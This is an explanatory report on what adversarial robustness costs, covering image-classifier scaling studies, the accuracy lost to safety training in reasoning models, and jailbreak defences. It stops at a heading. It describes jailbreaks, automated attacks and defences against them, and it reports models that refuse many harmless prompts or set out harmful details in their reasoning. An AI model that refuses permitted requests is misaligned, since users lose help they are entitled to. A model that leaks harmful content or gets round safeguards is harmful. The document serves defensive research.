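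In this table, the robust 2024 network has a standard accuracy of 93.7%, about one point below the ordinary network's 94.8%. This understates the loss, because the ordinary network in the first row is small and was trained without extra images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which would make the loss around six points. An attacker could still fool the 2024 network on 26 images out of 100.

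Developers who want the highest robust accuracy have also been choosing networks that need more computation to run. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, a WideResNet-28-10, the architecture in the first row, needs about 10.5 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image. A WideResNet-70-16, the architecture that led the table in 2020, needs 77.6 billion, more than seven times as many.

### A 2026 attempt to narrow the gap

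Researchers are still trying to reduce the loss of accuracy without adding images or computation. Wang and colleagues began with the training images nearest the decision boundary. Some earlier researchers thought these images should get more weight in training, and others thought they should get weaker attacks.

Wang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images that an attacker could make it misclassify with a change of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. They then varied the strength of the attacks on those images during training. The network's final robustness hardly changed, even when they left those images unaltered, and a suitably weak attack improved standard accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images made the network much less robust. They concluded that full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary mainly make the boundary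 needlessly complicated.

Their method attacks those images with a reduced, fixed strength and adds a second requirement. It makes two variants of each image, attacks both, and blends the results into one picture. It then trains the network so that its probabilities for the blended picture match a blend of its probabilities for the two unattacked variants. This is meant to make the network's output change gradually as the picture changes, instead of forcing the network to treat quite different pictures as identical.

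The basic version of the method reached 87.5% standard accuracy and 51.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. Its standard accuracy matched that of ordinary adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher. A variant tuned for robustness reached 52.1% robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy was nearly five points lower. Some of the gains are too small to trust. With a smaller network, the basic version beat the best of four rival methods by 0.2 points of robust accuracy, about as much as results varied between repeated runs.

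Wang and colleagues also combined the method with a stronger existing one and compared the result with 11 other methods, using published results for most of them. The combined method had the highest average of standard and robust accuracy, 67.2%. Plain adversarial training with weight averaging, a 2018 technique that averages a network's parameters during training, scored 66.7%. Eight years of better training methods had thus added about half a point to the average for a network of this size without extra data. This average is a crude measure, since a developer who expects attacks may care much more about robust accuracy, but even on robust accuracy alone the combined method beat its best rival by only 0.9 points.

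These networks are far smaller than the 2024 record holder and were trained without synthetic images, so the figures do not show how much the method would add at that scale. They do show that a loss of accuracy remains. The WideResNet-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained is about seven points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network of the same architecture in RobustBench.

### When robust training helps

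Adversarial training can lower a network's standard accuracy, but the features the network learns can be useful on other data. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) compares networks trained on ImageNet photographs with and without attacks. Adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 75.8% to 71.5%. The older and simpler AlexNet fell further, from 58.3% to 50.6%.

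Itazuri and colleagues then altered the test photographs in ways unrelated to an attack. One alteration repainted each photograph in the style of another picture, which replaces the fine texture of objects but keeps their outlines. Both versions of ResNet-50 did badly on these pictures, but the robust one got 11.1% right and the ordinary one 6.9%. The robust networks also did better after repeated use of a median filter, which removes weak edges and keeps strong ones. When the researchers reversed the colours, the robust ResNet-50 did worse, getting 23.3% right while the ordinary one got 32.4%. They concluded that robust networks rely more on outlines and large shapes and less on fine texture.

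To see whether such features help elsewhere, they used the ImageNet networks as starting points for training on ten image collections, both singly and in pairs joined at the last layer. On four collections of small pictures, including CIFAR-10 and house numbers from street photographs, a pair of robust networks tended to be more accurate than a pair of ordinary ones. On the six collections of larger pictures, including dogs, birds and food, the ordinary pair tended to do better. A pair with one network of each kind came close to the better of these two pairs on every collection. The pattern makes sense if ordinary networks depend on texture, since a picture 32 pixels across shows little texture.

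This gain is in standard accuracy on a new task, so it does not offset the loss on the original one. It matters to developers who adapt one trained network to many purposes. Later researchers took up the idea, and RobustBench lists applications of robust training found in studies up to 2020, including transfer learning, easier interpretation of networks and better performance on ordinary inputs.

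### A formula for robust training

More images and larger networks raised both accuracies, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried to calculate how much further adding more of each could raise them. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and with rare exceptions showed each image to a network only once. All the runs used TRADES with β = 5 and a ten-step attack.

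They also used seven generator settings that produced synthetic pictures of varying quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. The best setting had an FID of 1.65 and the worst 35.54.

They then looked for a formula that would predict the loss on attacked test images from the size of the network and the data:

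$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. The exponent β here has nothing to do with the weight in TRADES. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow. *E'* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Two of the quantities depend on the quality of the pictures:

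$$E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}, \qquad B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}$$

Lower-quality images raise *E'*, the irreducible part of the loss, and lower *B'*, the part that more images can remove. The remaining constants are *A* = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the formula's basic constants from 40 training runs on the highest-quality images, then its two quality exponents from three other image sets. The formula accurately predicted the loss for two sets they had left out, but it failed for the lowest-quality images. They also excluded small networks trained on very large sets, which did worse than the formula predicts. A more complicated formula that covered all the image sets led to similar conclusions.

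To turn loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results, which gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times L$$

With perfect pictures and no limit on computation, only the loss of 0.48 remains, and the line gives a predicted plateau of 90% accuracy. The plateau is lower for pictures that a developer can generate. An FID of 1.65 raises the remaining loss to 0.56, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, and with an FID of 14.26 the limit is about 70%. The more complicated formula puts the loss for perfect pictures at 0.52, which would lower their plateau to about 87%.

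### What a tenfold rise in computation buys

Training takes about 7,822 × *N* × *D* operations. The multiplier is large partly because each training step includes an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues measure the work in forward passes, each of which classifies an image once. They count an ordinary training step as three forward passes and an adversarial step as 27, of which 21 go into making the altered image and six into updating the network. The multiplier is also large because a network of this kind applies each parameter at many places in the picture.

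With ten times the computation, the best plan is to use about 3.1 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many pictures. Each of the first two terms in the formula then falls by about 24%, and *E'* stays where it is. Every further tenfold rise removes another 24% of a shrinking remainder. Putting the published constants into the formula gives these predictions:

| Training operations | Robust accuracy, best available pictures | Robust accuracy, perfect pictures |
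|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 70% | 74% |
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²² | 76% | 81% |
| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% | 84% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| No limit | 84% | 90% |

The published constants are rounded, so each entry could be off by a point or so. The accuracies are also for a 40-step attack, and networks score about one point higher against it than against the four attacks RobustBench uses.

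With the best available images, the returns to computation clearly diminish. Increasing computation from 10²¹ to 10²² operations adds about 2.5 points of robust accuracy, and the next tenfold increase adds about 1.9. The second increase requires ten times as many additional operations as the first, so each operation adds only about a thirteenth as much robust accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with an unlimited supply of real CIFAR-10 images. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The same chips could run 10²¹ operations in about a minute and a half.

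The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. By the formula for computation, the largest run used in the fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and 10³⁰ is four billion times as many. The fitted formula does match one result slightly beyond that range. Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling laws to choose settings for larger runs, and the best of these reached the record of 73.7% with roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, which is about what the formula gives. But a small error in an exponent, or a better training method, would make a large difference over nine more factors of ten.

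Better planning alone had already saved some computation. The scaling laws suggested that earlier record holders were too large and trained on too few pictures. With as much training computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.6%, about a point more, and it takes less than a third as much computation to run. According to the table above, gaining that point just by adding training computation would have taken roughly twice as much. The diminishing returns in the table apply to one recipe, and a new recipe can achieve higher accuracy with the same computation.

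Researchers have kept looking for better training methods since 2024. In 2026 Wang and colleagues still described adversarial training as one of the most effective ways to make a network robust, and the amount of computation it requires as a critical concern.

### Pictures that no longer match their labels

A plateau at 90% could mean that networks have a permanent weakness, or that some pictures in the test have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified these pictures, marking each answer as confident or not, and later classified the unaltered versions. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, also classified the attacked pictures.

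On average, the people correctly identified about 64% of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Assuming they would also have recognized the 7,371 pictures it got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the plateau. Some attacks had produced a blur with no clear object in it, and others had turned one object into another. One picture of a horse came to look like a different animal, and people disagreed with its label.

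The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four viewers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. The usual claim that a tenth of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels comes from the viewers' error rate of 9.5%, which includes ordinary mistakes, since the same viewers also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

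The network was therefore closer to human performance than its score suggested, but still 17 points short of it. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from how researchers define an attack. If an attack changes a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog, a developer who trains the network to keep labelling it "horse" is teaching it the wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attacks used in training can also produce such pictures, and suggested removing those pictures from the training data.

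The close match between 90.5% for people and 90% for the formula is weaker support for the plateau than it looks. The human score comes from only three people, all from one research group, who knew the picture collection well. The attacker designed the pictures to fool the network, so 90.5% doesn't measure how people would do against pictures designed to fool them. The plateau also moves by about three points depending on the formula. Both results suggest that a perfect score on this test is impossible, but the 727 pictures show this more directly.

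### A second study with a flatter curve

Debenedetti and colleagues had asked the same question a year earlier and found even smaller gains from computation. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than 10,000 hours of chip time. They varied the network size, the number of attack steps in training, the loss and several other settings. Some runs also used a million synthetic images.

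The researchers divided the runs into 19 groups by training computation, took the most robust network from each group, and fitted a power law in which robust accuracy is proportional to computation raised to the power 0.01. Under this fit, a tenfold increase in computation multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise a network from 60% to 61.4%. Each tenfold increase also multiplied the electricity bill and carbon emissions by about nine.

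The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a gain of about three points from increasing computation from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations, twice the gain found by Debenedetti and colleagues. The main reason is probably that Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images, while the later study used up to 100 million in the runs behind its formula. If a developer adds computation but no new images, the second term of the formula stays constant and soon dominates. Debenedetti and colleagues also reported that runs with synthetic images gained much more from extra computation than runs without them.

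Their results have other weaknesses, most of which they list. Their best network reached only 60.1%, when the record was 71%. They rebuilt one published recipe as closely as they could but got 59.9%, while its inventors had reported 63.6%. They took this gap as a sign that such methods depend on small details of the set-up. They ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how much of the scatter around the curve is due to chance. They also give the exponent to only one significant digit, so its true value could be 0.014, which would raise the gain from 1.4 points to nearly two.

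The two curves also differ in shape. The earlier one is a power law, which has no plateau, so it would pass 100% after about 22 more tenfold increases. Over any range a developer could afford, both predict slow growth. Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, but they used different data, code and formulas.

### Other attacks and other pictures

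The 90% plateau applies to one set of pictures and one definition of an attack. RobustBench also tests CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who is limited in the total change to a picture rather than the change to each pixel value. The total, measured as a straight-line distance, can be at most 0.5, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Changing every value by the full 8/255 would give a distance of about 1.7, which exceeds the limit.

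Under this definition, the leading network at the end of 2020 had a standard accuracy of 94.7% and a robust accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 91.1% and 65.9% for the leader under the per-pixel limit, which had the same architecture. The 94.7% is only slightly below the standard accuracy of the ordinary network in the table, though that network had no extra images to learn from. Robust accuracy against this kind of attack would presumably level off above 90%, because smaller changes spoil fewer pictures, but neither scaling study measured this.

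Other datasets are harder than CIFAR-10. Using the same architecture and ordinary adversarial training, Wang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 51.0% on CIFAR-10, 27.3% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 20.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. Standard accuracy fell too, from 87.5% on CIFAR-10 to 60.0% on CIFAR-100 and 47.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. With more classes, a model has more ways to be wrong, whether or not it is under attack. The constants that Bartoldson and colleagues found would have to be measured again for each dataset, and the team recommends doing so for larger images and other kinds of network.

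MultiRobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks against a wider range of attacks, with nine kinds at 20 strengths each, including attacks that warp the picture or shift its colours. It has separate rankings for average and worst-case performance across the attacks. A network that gains a few points against the per-pixel attack will not necessarily place higher in either ranking.

Bartoldson and colleagues thought the lack of a strong defence for such a simple image collection suggested that making large general-purpose models robust might be impractical or even impossible. Their experiments cannot test this. The plateau exists partly because an attack within the limit can change what a picture shows, making the original label wrong. By contrast, someone who rewords a harmful request to get it past a language model has to keep its meaning for the answer to be useful.

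## What safety and robustness training costs language models

A developer can train a language model to refuse harmful requests, or train it against an attacker who keeps rewording a request until the model complies. The general ability that a model loses through safety training is called the safety tax, and most published figures for it come from refusal training without an attacker. In one experiment from 2025, three models lost between 15 and 23 points on a science test. Two methods from 2026 avoid much of this loss, but one makes the model refuse far more harmless questions. Researchers have much less evidence about how training against an attacker affects a model's general ability.

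### Training to refuse and training against an attacker

In refusal training, the developer collects harmful questions, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to produce the refusals. A tester then asks the model new, undisguised harmful questions, without rewording any it refuses, and counts the harmful answers.

In adversarial training, as with image classifiers, the developer searches for attacks that beat the current model and trains the model on them. Testers also have to search for attacks, because a model can block every attack on a fixed list and still fail against one designed for that model.

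Many studies train or test a model on a fixed set of known jailbreaks, which are harder for the model to handle than open questions but easier than an attacker who adapts.

### How refusal training weakened reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Three different groups had made them by further training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. This training improved their reasoning but made them more willing to answer harmful questions. The original model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of such questions, and the reasoning model s1.1 to 60.4%.

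Huang and colleagues then trained each model on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, pairs every harmful question with the same short piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. SafeChain, from another group, gives a long chain of reasoning for each question.

Each model was asked 1,000 harmful questions, and a moderation model judged the answers for harmfulness. All three models were tested for reasoning on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions.

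| Model | GPQA accuracy before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 15.16 points for the DeepSeek model and 14.64 points for LIMO, more than a quarter of each model's correct answers. The s1.1 model lost 23.24 points. The original Qwen model had scored 40.4% on this test before any training in reasoning, so DirectRefusal removed all the accuracy the three models had gained from that training.

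The s1.1 model also got worse at mathematics. It solved 12 of 30 competition problems before DirectRefusal training and 4 afterwards. Its average score on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for one and then the other, but the SafeChain results in their table are less clear-cut. After SafeChain training, LIMO lost eight points of accuracy and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. The DeepSeek model became only a little safer and lost only one point, which is two questions on the usual 198-question version of GPQA and could easily be chance.

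These figures measure how often a model breaks a content policy when asked to. One of the harmful questions that Huang and colleagues show is a request for a Spanish swear word. Nobody tried to get around the refusals, so the 15-point loss came from training the model to refuse undisguised requests, and a jailbreak might still have worked. DirectRefusal training took very little computation, only ten minutes on eight chips.

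### Safety examples in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little with SafeChain because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's text. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a remedy on this suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Training text from another model or a person contains many phrases that the model being trained would rarely write. Training on that text changes how the model writes and reasons in general, when the developer only wanted it to refuse certain requests.

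The method, DGR, has the model rewrite the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. A filter rejects any rewrite that is longer than 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or that comments on the task instead of doing it, and restores the original. The developer then trains the model on the resulting examples in the ordinary way.

Xie and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training.

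| Safety dataset | Reasoning accuracy, original text | Reasoning accuracy, rewritten text | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |

The paper's summary gives the gains as +30.2% for DirectRefusal and +21.2% for R1-ACT, meaning percentage points. The relative gain in accuracy after DirectRefusal was 163%, mainly because the starting figure was so low. Even with rewritten text, the model's accuracy ended between 9 and 16 points below its original level.

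Two further experiments by Xie and colleagues support the explanation. When they added more of the original safety examples, the model moved further from its former way of writing and its reasoning got worse. When they replaced a larger share of the examples with rewritten ones, the model stayed closer to its former way of writing and reasoned better. Unfamiliar wording may not be the only cause, since rewriting may also change the length or variety of the examples, among other things. The small gain on STAR-1 also suggests that something else contributes.

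They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. Apparently the model could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and needed only a little training to refuse them. If so, developers who train on a thousand examples are changing the model more than necessary.

A token limit may have distorted the tests of reasoning. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, so a model that reasons at length may have run out of tokens before it finished answering. Even before any safety training, the s1.1 model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, which was half the score of the Qwen model it came from.

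Unlike Huang and colleagues, they included jailbreaks in their safety tests. On 250 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the model trained on the original DirectRefusal text gave unsafe responses to 1.2%, and the one trained on rewritten text to 8.8%. Part of the recovered reasoning therefore came from weaker resistance to jailbreaks. With STAR-1, however, rewriting reduced unsafe responses from 4.4% to 2.8%, and with R1-ACT there were none with either the original or the rewritten text. Because the prompts came from a fixed collection, these rates do not measure how the models would fare against someone who kept trying.

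### Rewards for reasoning about safety

Developers can also teach safety through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model then learns from its own text, which should help if unfamiliar text causes the damage. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

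Each response to a harmful prompt could earn points for identifying the risk in its reasoning, for containing nothing harmful in the reasoning or the answer, for keeping the two consistent, and for offering something useful besides a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4o awarded the points, and it agreed with human graders in at least 90% of cases. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use that word only for rewards that a simple program can compute, such as whether a sum is right.

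To protect reasoning, Sun and colleagues mixed mathematics, programming and general questions into the training. At every step, a program works out two changes to the model's parameters. One would most improve safety and the other would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, the program removes the conflicting part of the safety change. Writing the safety change as *s* and the reasoning change as *r*, the corrected safety change is

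$$\tilde{s} = s - \frac{\min(0,\; s \cdot r)}{\lVert r \rVert^{2}}\; r$$

The product *s* · *r* is negative when the two changes conflict. Suppose a model had only two parameters, the safety change *s* was (3, −1), and the reasoning change *r* was (0, 2). The product is −2 and the squared length of *r* is 4, so the formula adds half of *r* to *s* and gives (3, 0). The first parameter still moves as safety requires, and the second no longer moves in the direction that harms reasoning.

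Sun and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, the safety change does not lower reasoning when this correction is applied. The approximation holds for very small steps. Over many steps of ordinary size, their theorem still allows a loss, which can grow with the sum of the squared step sizes and with the curvature of the reasoning measure, which nobody knows for a real model. The guarantee also covers only the reasoning questions used in training.

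In practice, the loss was small. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4%, the 7-billion model's fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the 14-billion model's rose from 73.4% to 73.8%. Some scores on individual tests changed more. The 7-billion model solved 66 of 166 problems in one programming test before safety training and 56 afterwards.

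Much of the protection came from the choice of model and data, since competing methods also lowered scores less here than in the earlier experiments. Ordinary training on STAR-1 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average by four points. The same dataset had lowered the s1.1 model's score by 17 points in experiments by Xie and colleagues, which used different tests. A developer therefore cannot assume that safety training will lower one model's scores by as much as it lowered another's. Without the gradient correction, the score on 500 mathematics problems would have been about 2.5 points lower, and the score on the programming test would have been about one point, or two problems, lower.

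The safety tests included known jailbreaks and automated attacks. The 7-billion-parameter model's safe responses to the WildJailbreak prompts rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. Sun and colleagues' model resisted three automated attack methods 97.3% of the time on average. How much this proves depends on whether the attacks were developed against the finished model or carried over from another one. Attacks developed against the finished model are a much harder test, as Mądry and colleagues found with image classifiers.

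### False refusals

A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful if it refuses to answer harmless questions. Testers measure this with questions that look harmful but are not, such as how to "kill" a frozen program.

The most common test, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, along with 200 that a model should refuse. A judge, usually another language model, sorts the responses into full answers, full refusals and partial refusals. OKTest has 300 harmless prompts in its main part, and FalseReject draws its test questions from a collection of 16,000. These tests deliberately use harmless prompts that are easy to misread, so the false refusal rate among ordinary users would normally be much lower. The tests are also small, and a single harmless prompt in XSTest changes the false refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points.

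Sun and colleagues ran these tests on several versions of their 7-billion-parameter model. The last column is the average share of safe responses to two sets of harmful prompts.

| Version of the model | False refusals, XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 2.0% | 59.3% |
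| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts in training | 42% | 36% | 65% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 10% | 18% | 39% | 22.3% | 96.0% |

Sun and colleagues' method has the best balance of the two measures among these versions, as they stress, but it raised false refusals from 4.7% to 22.3%. Before they added harmless prompts to the training, the model refused nearly half of the harmless questions.

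The headline safety results match the version trained without harmless prompts, and the 64.8% average for general ability appears to come from that version too. The model in which Sun and colleagues preserved nearly all reasoning ability therefore also refused 47.7% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding questions in these tests. Adding harmless prompts to the training data cut the refusal rate by more than half, but unsafe responses rose from 1.0% to 4.0%.

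SafeChain caused almost no false refusals, but it did little to stop harmful answers. No version in the table gives more than 90% safe responses while keeping false refusals at the original model's rate.

### A claim to improve both at once

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, report a defence that blocks more jailbreaks and causes fewer false refusals. It works while the model generates text and doesn't change the model's parameters, so any drawbacks don't come from training. The result would be evidence that resisting jailbreaks need not increase false refusals.

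For each token it writes, a language model gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. TERM measures how evenly the model spreads this weight, and compares the result with the spread while the model was reading the prompt. If the spread becomes wider and stays wider, a running signal, *C*, rises from 0 towards 1. TERM then multiplies the change that one of the model's layers makes to its internal state by

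$$\omega = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C)$$

With β = 9, the setting for the Llama model, the layer has its normal effect when *C* is 0, no effect when *C* is about 0.11, and the reverse of its normal effect when *C* is above about 0.22. The formula doesn't refer to harm, so whether it stops harmful answers and spares harmless ones has to be tested by experiment.

Dang and colleagues tested it on seven kinds of jailbreak and on the harmless prompts of XSTest and OKTest. All three of their main models resisted the jailbreaks better and refused fewer of the harmless prompts.

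| Model | Jailbreaks blocked, before | With TERM | False refusals, before | With TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 97.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 89.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

TERM blocked more jailbreaks on average for each of nine other models, but the false refusal rate fell for five and rose for four. It rose from 8.7% to 11.7% for Gemma3-4B and from 2.9% to 7.4% for Qwen3-14B.

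Averages also hide that a single model can improve on some prompts and get worse on others. On 650 attack prompts, TERM stopped 103 that had worked on Qwen3-14B but let through 56 that the model had blocked without TERM. On 550 harmless prompts, it corrected 9 false refusals and caused 33 new ones.

On the Llama model, the settings that Dang and colleagues adopted gave the fewest false refusals on XSTest of those they compared. If they chose the settings for that reason, the low rate partly reflects fitting to the test. When they changed the strength of the defence, false refusals stayed at or below 6.0%, compared with 7.2% for the undefended model. The choice of layer mattered much more, and applying the correction at the last layer made the model refuse more than 96% of harmless prompts.

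TERM reduced general ability somewhat. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 2.7 points for Llama, 3.8 for Qwen and 0.1 for Gemma. Qwen had made so few mistakes before that its drop meant 43% more wrong answers. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than a point. The Llama model kept 94.3% of its speed.

Some rival defences show why testers need to check the quality of answers as well as refusals. ROSE, for example, more than doubled the share of jailbreaks that the Llama model blocked, and false refusals rose by only four points. But when a judge compared answers to ordinary instructions, it preferred ROSE's to the undefended model's in only 2.8% of cases. It preferred TERM's in 50.5% of cases, about what would be expected if TERM's answers were as good as the undefended model's.

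Dang and colleagues have not tested the defence against attackers who know about it. They used the same attack prompts against every defence, and left adaptive attacks and attacks spread over several messages to future work. When a defence relies on detecting one internal signal, attackers can search for attacks that do not produce it. So far, the experiments support only the claim that, on some models, the defence can block more of the known jailbreaks without refusing more harmless questions.

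### Attack and defence as models grow

To find out what happens when attackers and defenders both have more computing power, researchers need a test in which the attacker searches for attacks that work. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters.

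Most of their tasks ask the model to classify a text, for example as spam or as a favourable film review. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a label, so that a program could tell at once whether an attack had worked. They also had to limit the attacker, since text has no agreed ε. In their main attack, a search program could only add ten tokens to the end of the text. It had access to the model's parameters and worked out a separate attack for each text.

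Larger models were not always more robust. On the film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference.

The attacker's computing power had a much more regular effect. The attack's success rate rose smoothly as the search ran longer, both for models with adversarial training and for those without it.

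In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the model and then trained it on 1,000 attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but each example took so much more computation that smaller models reached the same level with less computation overall. However, larger models' resistance more often extended to kinds of attack that were not in the training data.

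Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker must spend when the defender spends more. On spam, they measured the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and plotted it against the computation spent on adversarial training. With both on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. This corresponds to a relationship of the form

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

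where *D* is the defender's computation and *A* is what the attacker needs. If *s* were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, a defender who spent a hundred times as much would force the attacker to spend ten times as much. When both double their spending, the attacker gains.

This is a diminishing return, measured by the attacker's effort. Defence may still be worthwhile, because the developer trains a model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to search again for every text. Even a slow rise in the effort per attack can deter someone who needs thousands of attacks. A universal jailbreak would remove this advantage, since the attacker would search once and use the result many times.

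Howe and colleagues found that the attacker had the advantage at every model size they tested, but the balance may shift as models grow. For a given amount of computation used for defence, attacking a larger model took more computation. They suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

Resistance of this kind could have its own safety tax, but these experiments can't measure it well because a model that can only output "spam" or "not spam" has no general ability left to lose. The nearest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, whose training data included collections of real jailbreak prompts and whose models stayed within 1.5 points of their original average. Those prompts were fixed in advance, and searching for new attacks on the model during training might have required larger changes to its parameters.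 The 15-point losses from DirectRefusal are also a poor guide, because that training involved no attacker and used text that later work suggests was needlessly disruptive.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also try to make a model more robust by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which uses more computation on each request. In a 2025 study from OpenAI, Zaremba and colleagues suggested that this extra computation can reliably improve robustness, according to the summary by Howe and colleagues. This defence leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it cannot damage the model's abilities in the way that refusal training can. However, every answer takes longer and costs more to produce, including answers to the great majority of users who attack nothing. The filters that some developers place around a model have similar drawbacks.

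This finding seems to conflict with evidence that reasoning training made models less safe, but the studies made different comparisons. Zaremba and colleagues varied how long a model reasons, while Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues compared models before and after they had learned to reason. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% when Qwen was trained to become s1.1. In the 7-billion-parameter models that Xie and colleagues tested, safe responses fell from 82.8% to 38.3% on average over three tests. A model could become less safe when it learns to reason, and then behave more safely the longer it reasons.

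Longer reasoning should help only if the model uses it to consider whether to comply. Otherwise the model may use the extra time to work out a better answer to a harmful question. In their survey, Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning can help detect harmful content and improve robustness, but that leading reasoning models often have at least as many weaknesses as other models.

A model may also set out harmful details in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer, which matters if users can read the reasoning. In a test of both the reasoning and the answer, 71.8% of the final answers from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were safe, but its reasoning passed only 24.6% of the time. After the training by Sun and colleagues, the figures rose to 98.9% and 77.9%. Even then, roughly a fifth of the safe answers followed reasoning that had missed the danger or added to it.

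## What deployed safeguards cost, and how much harder they make attacks

Refusal training and adversarial training change the model itself. Developers can also add separate filters that block harmful requests and answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its filters added nearly a quarter to the computation needed to run a model in early 2025, and about 1% a year later. British government testers have found that an expert now needs hours to jailbreak the best-protected models, when ten minutes was once enough, but they have still broken every system they tested.

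### How a classifier guards a model

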